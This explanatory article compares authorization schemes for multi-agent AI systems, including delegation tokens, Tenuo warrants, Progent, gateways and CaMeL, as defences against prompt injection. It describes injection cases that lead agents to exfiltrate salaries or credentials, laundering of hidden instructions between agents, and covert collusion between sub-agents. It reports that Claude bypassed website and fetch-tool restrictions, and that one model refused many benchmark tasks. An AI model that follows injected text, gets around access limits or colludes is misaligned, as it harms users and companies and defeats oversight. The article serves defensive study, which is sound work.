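Prakash also timed a delegation with a real language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, over ten runs. Creating the token, adding a block and verifying the result took 2.35 ms on average, out of a total of 2,749 ms. The two calls to the model took nearly all the rest. The totals varied from 2,500 to 3,011 ms, a spread more than 200 times AIP's share, so a user would not notice the time AIP adds.

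Verification alone took 1.46 ms in these runs, a tiny delay, though about twice the slowest average in the table. A program that checks a token only occasionally probably takes longer per check than one that does nothing else.

A test on one computer leaves out the time a server needs to fetch an identity document over the internet when it first encounters an issuer from another company. That fetch could easily take longer than all of AIP's calculations together.

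The March paper also doesn't compare AIP with an OAuth server, which Prakash lists as future work. The package page gives about 20 ms for OAuth and 2.3 ms for AIP, but the OAuth figure comes from a simulated token exchange. Even if it were accurate, 20 ms would be less than 1% of the run time with Gemini, so companies have better reasons than speed to choose one over the other.

### Six hundred attacks

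To test security, Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each against AIP, plain signed JSON Web Tokens and a system with no signatures:

| Attack | AIP refused | Plain signed tokens refused |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool the agent wasn't given | 100 | 100 |
| Delegate beyond the maximum depth | 100 | 0 |
| Present an expired token | 100 | 100 |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | 100 | 100 |
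| Delegate without stating a purpose | 100 | 0 |
| Change a character in the token | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 600 of 600 | 400 of 600 (67%) |

The system with no signatures refused nothing. The comparison is fairer than it looks, because the security company Knostic scanned about 2,000 MCP servers in 2025 and found that none required authentication. AIP would have made those servers much more secure, but so would a plain signed token.

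The 67% reflects the choice of attacks more than the strength of the tokens. Plain tokens stopped every attempt at four of the attacks and none at the other two. If Prakash had added two more attacks that any signature stops, the tokens' score would have been 75%. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little information because a verifier normally returns the same result for the same token, so the 600 attempts are closer to six independent results.

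The two attacks that only AIP stopped break its rules requiring a depth limit and a statement of purpose. An ordinary JSON Web Token has neither rule, so a verifier can't enforce them. A fairer conclusion is that AIP has two extra features and that they work.

Neither feature is hard to get around. A verifier can check that the purpose isn't empty but not that it is true, so an agent could write "research" every time. The depth limit counts blocks rather than agents, so a specialist at the maximum depth can't append a block for a helper but can give the helper a copy of its own token. The copy will work because AIP tokens are bearer tokens.

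Prakash tested an expired token but not a stolen one that was still valid, which AIP would have accepted. None of the six attacks used a false delegator's name either.

A verifier that refuses every attack can also refuse legitimate requests. The March paper reports that the software rejected every attempt to widen a token, including attempts to raise a budget, but it gives no rate for legitimate requests refused by mistake. The August draft explains that the old budget check could reject valid chains or, if the verifier supplied a suitable value, accept everything. Prakash has since replaced that check.

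None of these tests measured whether agents did less harm. The attacks used malformed or forbidden tokens, and the runs with Gemini measured only time. Nobody hid an instruction in a document to see what the model would do, or how much damage it could cause with a narrow token compared with a broad one.

### Tenuo's warrants

Tenuo makes the reference implementation of AATs and calls its tokens "warrants". A developer puts a guard around each tool, and the agent's software signs every call with the agent's private key. The guard checks the warrant and the signature before it runs the tool. In an example from Tenuo's introduction, a warrant lets an agent send email only to addresses that end in "@company.com", and the guard blocks a message to "attacker@evil.com".

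The software works with many common kits for building agents, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's. For MCP, it attaches the warrant and the proof to the tool call, so a tool server with Tenuo's code can check them. It also comes with conditions for file paths, web addresses and shell commands, which are useful for agents but go beyond the AAT draft's core set. Another company's verifier might therefore reject a warrant that contains one.

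In May 2026 Tenuo described the software as a beta. By November, when version 0.3.5 was available, Tenuo called it stable and ready for production. The software supported signed revocation lists, approvals that need several people's signatures, and signed receipts that record each decision. One component only reports its decisions without blocking anything. This is useful for testing a policy, but a developer who left it in place by mistake would have no protection.

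Tenuo says that a verifier needs less than 50 microseconds to check a warrant. That is about the same as for AIP's single-hop token in Rust, though Tenuo's documentation doesn't give the test conditions beside the figure. The company's May introduction said that its core rules "are formally verified", but Niyikiza's June draft described that work as in progress.

### A wallet the model can't open

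In September 2026, Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs proposed a system in which the user's own key signs the first token. Each later token names the agent it is for, and a service can make that agent prove its identity by signing a random string the service has just chosen. This prevents an intruder from preparing proofs in advance, which they could do with AATs.

The keys and credentials stay in a wallet, a separate program outside the language model's context. An agent can have the wallet prove to an airline, for example, that the user belongs to a loyalty scheme. In the safest version, the wallet sends the proof straight to the airline and tells the agent only whether it succeeded. A hidden instruction then can't make the model reveal a credential, because the model never has it. The instruction could still make the agent request many proofs and gradually give away a lot about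 the user, so Subramanian and Sengupta suggest limiting the number of requests and asking the user to approve each one.

The example is booking a holiday in Paris. A coordinating agent called Atlas first gives a flight agent and a hotel agent tokens that let them hold seats and rooms but not pay. Atlas then shows the user the whole plan. If the user agrees, Atlas revokes those tokens and issues new ones for the actual bookings, with more precise amounts. The user has to grant Atlas permission to pay before it can issue the new tokens, because Atlas can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

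This seems a sensible way to divide a risky job. A flight agent that goes wrong in the first stage might hold the wrong seat, which costs much less than buying it. But the system places heavy demands on the services. An airline or bank would need the user's public key on file before it could accept a token, and would normally contact another service to check whether anyone had revoked it. Subramanian and Sengupta accept the delay this check adds so that tokens can be cancelled quickly. They report no measurements, so it isn't clear how long a booking would take.

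### Trials with live agents

Tenuo came closer to the missing experiment in March 2026 with a demonstration that used two live agents built with LangGraph. According to a third-party summary, *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents*, one agent was investigating a set of logs that contained a hidden instruction to read stored credentials. The verifier blocked the read because the agent's warrant didn't cover those credentials. It also blocked an attempt to send data to an attacker's website, because the agent had no permission to send anything. When an attacker copied the warrant and used it from another agent, the verifier blocked that attempt as well.

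These are the right kinds of attack to test, and the software stopped them as designed. But a few chosen attacks can't show how often agents would follow such instructions in ordinary work, or how often a warrant would be too narrow for an honest investigation.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that limits an agent to the permissions that everyone in its delegation chain has in common. In tests, the component that makes permission decisions narrowed authority correctly every time and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam left testing the full system with live agents as the next step.

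The AgentDojo benchmark is suitable for comparing full and narrowed tokens. It gives agents realistic tasks involving email, banking and travel bookings, and hides hostile instructions in what they read. Tallam plans to draw attacks from it and to measure useful work as well as safety. A researcher could run the same agents on the same tasks twice, once with the orchestrator's full token and once with narrowed ones, and count both harmful actions and finished tasks. Counting finished tasks matters because an agent with no permissions would have a perfect safety score.

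## What a valid token cannot prevent

Each of the 600 attacks that Prakash tried broke a rule, for instance by using a forbidden tool or an expired token. An attacker who can influence what an agent reads doesn't need to break any rules, because the agent already has a valid token and may misuse it.

Niyikiza claims that injected instructions can't make an agent use tools outside its token's scope. This is true if the verifier works. But a company also wants to know that injected instructions can't do serious harm. That depends on four more conditions, any of which can fail: the scope must fit the task, every route to the files must go through a verifier, the tools must do what the token's wording suggests, and serious harm must be impossible through permitted actions alone.

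### Turning a request into conditions

When Dana asks for "the management report", someone has to translate that into folders, operations and times. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules such as "allow read_emails when recent = 20". Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. Progent keeps its rules in that software rather than in a token, but an orchestrator has to make the same choices when it narrows a token.

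The model writes the first rules before it reads any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text can't influence them. An orchestrator that read the documents before choosing the sub-agent's permissions would lose this protection.

Often the user's request doesn't contain enough information to determine which permissions the agent will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. In it, Alice asks the reader to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, which takes three more tools. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would take another tool. Both requests for wider access come from text the agent has read, but only Alice's is legitimate.

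Progent lets the model propose new rules as the agent works. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true, compares them with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones didn't, and otherwise requires approval. AATs use the same containment test between parent and child. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of updates needed approval.

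Shi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. They also used a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB):

| Rules | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| Model writes them once | 2.5% | Not given |
| Model writes and updates them, with every update approved | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| A careful person reviews or writes them | 0% | 0% |

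The zeros depend on a security-conscious person who would, for example, never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. Most of the failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

Rules that are too broad let more attacks succeed, and rules that are too narrow leave more tasks unfinished. Shi and colleagues found little of either problem. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), a competing system, agents using Progent finished 59 of 97 harmless tasks, and at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded. Some of the 38 unfinished tasks would probably have failed even without any rules.

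*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when writing such policies by hand, and that hostile text could cause Progent's update step to loosen them. The solver can detect the loosening, but someone still has to reject the change.

### Why people go back to broad tokens

Suppose a task needs 20 separate permissions and the model predicts each correctly 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, only about 36% of such tasks will finish without a refusal. In the rest, the agent has to stop and get a wider token, perhaps by asking Dana.

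After a week of interruptions from agents, an administrator may well give every agent access to all folders except Payroll. The interruptions then stop, and nobody notices the extra access until something goes wrong. Most of the leaked PyPI tokens were similarly broad.

A company can be less strict where mistakes matter less. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues let agents use every non-sensitive, read-only tool and relied on the model's rules for the other tools. That avoids many refusals, but an agent that can read a lot is more dangerous if it can also send messages.

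### Services that accept only a broad key

Many services can't check narrowed tokens. They give a customer one API key for the whole account and accept any request that contains it.

The company can put a proxy in front of such a service. The proxy stores the key, and agents get only narrowed tokens. When the sub-agent asks to read a document, the proxy checks its token, adds the key to the request and forwards it. The service doesn't have to change, but its logs will show every request as coming from the proxy, so the company needs the proxy's logs to find out which agent made each one.

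The proxy works only if agents have no other way to reach the service. If the old key is still in a script that a sub-agent can read, the sub-agent can bypass the proxy. The company should therefore replace the key when it installs the proxy, and block direct connections from the agents' machines to the service.

Built-in tools are another gap. Progent can run as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but then it can't control tools inside the agent that don't use an external MCP connection. If the sub-agent has a built-in command line on a machine where Payroll appears as a network drive, it can open the salaries from there, and the proxy never receives a request to refuse. Shi and colleagues also offer a version that developers add to the agent's code, which does cover built-in tools.

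*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a practical reason not to rely on the model to respect limits. Claude bypassed restrictions on real websites to reach data that required a token or a fee, and also bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

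If a model can treat a website's restriction as an obstacle, it can do the same with a sentence in its instructions, so the limit has to be in software that the model can't change. The software covering every route is just as important, because Claude found a way past the fetch tool's limits even though they were in software.

The proxy also resembles Hardy's compiler, because it has broad authority and acts on requests from others. If a bug made the proxy forward a request without checking it against the token, the sub-agent would have access to the whole account.

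### When a name leads somewhere else

A verifier compares words in a request with words in a token. Niyikiza leaves it to the tool to connect those words to the right resource.

A name can come to refer to something different while a token is valid. Suppose the sub-agent may send email only to "report-team@example.com", which is a mailing list. If the list's owner adds an outside consultant at 12:05, a message sent at 12:06 goes to the consultant too, even though the request still matches the token exactly.

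Timing can cause a similar problem with files. A tool might check that a name refers to a document in Project_X and then open it. If someone replaces the document with a shortcut to Payroll between those two steps, the tool opens the wrong file. It is safer to open the file first and then check which file it is, preferably by a permanent identifier.

A tool may do more than its name suggests. If "read_file" loads images from URLs in a document, reading that document sends requests to outside servers. A token that allows only reading won't prevent this, so someone has to review what each tool does before writing tokens for it.

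### Does the confused deputy go away?

Niyikiza says AATs mitigate confused deputy attacks. Whoever delegates the work can name the resource in the token, so the agent doesn't need broad authority of its own.

If a sub-agent's token covers a single document and a hidden instruction tells it to open another, the verifier will refuse the request. But if the token covers all 400 documents in Project_X, the instruction can steer the sub-agent from one to another. Niyikiza acknowledges this and recommends making the token as narrow as the task permits.

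Narrowing a sub-agent's token protects the company if hidden text misleads the sub-agent, but not if it misleads the orchestrator. Dana asked for a report and didn't choose any files, so the orchestrator's model chose them, using a token that covers both folders. If hidden text leads the model to conclude that the report needs individual salaries, the orchestrator can read them or make a valid token that lets a sub-agent read them.

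The confused deputy problem can return if an agent has two tokens, say one for the report and one for an audit that needs Payroll, and its software tries each until one works. The agent could then carry out a hidden instruction in a report document with the audit's authority, much as Tymshare's compiler carried out a customer's request with its own. Hardy's solution worked because a programmer had tied each capability to a purpose. An agent's software can do something similar by attaching the current job's token itself instead of letting the model choose.

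### One permitted action

An agent can cause harm using only permitted requests. A hidden instruction could make the summarizing sub-agent leave out a large loss or invent a sale. The sub-agent would still read only Project_X and finish before 12:10, so every request would pass the token check.

Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's attacks because a rule that lets the agent do its job also allows the attacks. They persuade a travel agent, whose job includes booking hotels, to choose a different hotel from the one the user would have wanted.

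In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks. Muruaga's system checks the type of action an agent is taking, the resource it is acting on, and its previous actions. In 510 of the cases, the attacker wanted one directly harmful action, and 60.4% of those attacks got past these checks. They used actions within the agent's permissions, so stopping them would have required checking the details of each request.

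AATs can check some of those details. For instance, a limit on who may receive payments would stop an agent from paying a stranger, but not from paying an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

### Read, then send

Suppose the sub-agent that works out the salary total has permission to read Payroll and to send email, so that it can report to the finance manager. One of the payroll files contains a hidden instruction to email everyone's salary to an outside address. The sub-agent reads the salaries at 12:04 and emails them to that address at 12:05. The verifier allows both requests because the token permits each action, and nothing in the token connects the two.

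*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about sandboxes, which restrict the programs and network connections an agent can use. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

The simplest remedy is to put the finance manager's address in the token as the only permitted recipient. This stops the attack, and the verifier can check the recipient offline. The restriction doesn't work when the agent needs to write to people whose addresses nobody knew in advance.

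Muruaga's system instead bans combinations of actions. A gateway in front of all the tools keeps a record of what has happened in the session. If the company bans the pair "read confidential data" and "send externally", an agent that has done one can't do the other. Delegation combines the limits of the delegating agent (1) with those of the new agent's role (2):

```
resources:      R1 ∩ R2
actions:        A1 ∩ A2
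data classes:   D1 ∩ D2
banned pairs:   X1 ∪ X2
```

The first three lines keep only what the two sets have in common. The last line keeps every ban from either set, because more bans mean less authority.

An attacker can try to get around a banned pair by adding a step. The sub-agent could read the salaries, write them to a shared document, and then send the document in an internal message. No two of those actions form a banned pair, so Muruaga also allows bans on longer sequences.

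To test the gateway without depending on whether a model fell for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo's four settings, most kinds of data theft succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway, and none succeeded with it. The gateway also stopped all 544 data-theft attacks in InjecAgent. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome if the list of bans is complete. But when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data-theft attacks succeeded.

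The protection also ends with the session. A sub-agent could save the salaries to a file at noon, and a different job could email the file that afternoon. Muruaga split an attack this way, and the gateway allowed it.

A ban on combining certain actions, like a spending limit, requires a shared record of earlier actions, so a verifier can't enforce it with just the token and a clock. If two sub-agents send requests at the same moment, the gateway has to handle them one at a time, or it might allow both actions in a banned pair.

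The bans and Muruaga's other checks made agents less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person handled approvals.

One difficulty is that the record shows whether the agent has read Payroll, but not where the data went. After reading the salaries, the agent couldn't email a caterer about lunch.

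### Following the data with CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks the data itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes CaMeL's two parts as an arrangement of two language models and a set of labels on data. CaMeL's labels are called "capabilities", but an agent can't present one to a service as it would a capability token.

The first model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program. For the salary total, it might write this:

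```
files = read_folder("Payroll")
total = second_model("Add up the salaries", files)
send_email(to="finance manager", body=total)
```

The second model reads the files but can't use any tools. If it follows a hidden instruction, it may return a wrong total, but it can't add a line to the program or change the recipient. The software that runs the program also labels each value with its sources, so "total" is labeled as coming from Payroll. A policy can then prevent anyone outside the finance team from receiving data with that label.

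The approaches give different results once the agent has read Payroll:

| Email | Token that allows reading and sending | Ban on reading, then sending externally | CaMeL with a policy for Payroll data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary total to the finance manager | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lunch order to a caterer | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Salaries to an outside address | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

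CaMeL's labels are useful only if someone has written a policy that uses them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Some requests also leave important decisions to the documents. In one test, a user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model couldn't predict those instructions, so it wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. With policies off, this program let the attacker choose what the agent did.

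Paying a bill raises the same difficulty. If Dana asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, the agent has to get the account number from that document. An attacker who can edit the document can change the number, and the payment would still be what Dana literally asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems fail to solve much the same few cases, and treats them as a limit of data tracking in general. The company would need another safeguard, such as a list of known suppliers.

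### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL was designed for one agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with several. They asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. A notification agent sent the messages. All three agents ran CaMeL without policies.

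The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's first model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that messaged Julie and then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

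A narrowed token would have stopped this attack. The user had named Julie and Slack, so the orchestrator could have given the notification agent a token that allowed only Slack messages to Julie. The notification agent might still have planned the email, but a verifier would have refused it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into instructions and data. The software rejects the instructions if any part of them depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's first model never receives the data, which keeps its labels, so a policy about Payroll would still apply after a hand-over. But the software can miss some indirect dependencies, such as when a condition in untrusted data determines a value without being copied into it.

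Agents might also cooperate in ways their owner didn't intend. One sub-agent could have a token for reading Payroll and another a token for sending email, and each token would look harmless alone. The first agent could hide salaries in the wording of an ordinary progress note, and the second could email the note out. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research finding that detecting secret collusion between agents may require combining evidence from several of them. A verifier that checks one chain at a time doesn't have that evidence. Muruaga's gateway could refuse the email if both agents worked in the same session.

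### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. They also counted how many harmless tasks the agents finished:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks finished without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
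| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With CaMeL in each agent, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model, and with multi-CaMeL none did. The task figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 of 97 tasks it didn't refuse.

With multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed the protection most, completed about two thirds fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed almost a quarter fewer, although no attack had succeeded against it without the protection. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, so GPT-5.5 could still be vulnerable without protection. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which attacks succeeded against each of 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

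Most of the unfinished tasks failed because CaMeL writes its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do only what its program provides for. It would struggle with Alice's email for the same reason. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the planning model had to write long plans to cover the many situations the agent might meet.

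CaMeL is also slower and uses more text. On 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL, against 6.3 with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed nearly three times as much input and output. For a report that takes all afternoon, the delay probably matters less than the unfinished tasks.

### A bound on the damage

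A narrowed token limits what an agent can do even when every other defense fails. If the summarizing sub-agent fully follows a hidden instruction, the most it can do is read Project_X until 12:10 and write a false summary.

The company can tighten this limit by having the orchestrator divide the 400 documents among ten sub-agents, each with a token for 40. An instruction hidden in one document can then reach only 40 documents through the sub-agent that reads it. Muruaga proves that the resources within reach never increase from one hand-over to the next, but they can stay the same, so the benefit depends on how much each agent narrows its tokens.

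A token limits only the agent that holds it, but the hidden text may reach other agents. The sub-agents send their summaries to the orchestrator, whose token covers both folders. If a summary repeats the hidden instruction and the orchestrator follows it, the attacker can still reach Payroll. To find the worst case, the company has to consider the tokens of every agent that might read the text, directly or in a summary.

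The orchestrator's software could start a separate agent to read the summaries and assemble the report, with its own key and a token that only lets it write one new file. The orchestrator's broad token would stay with a part of the system that never reads the summaries. The finished report might still contain a false figure, which Dana would have to notice.
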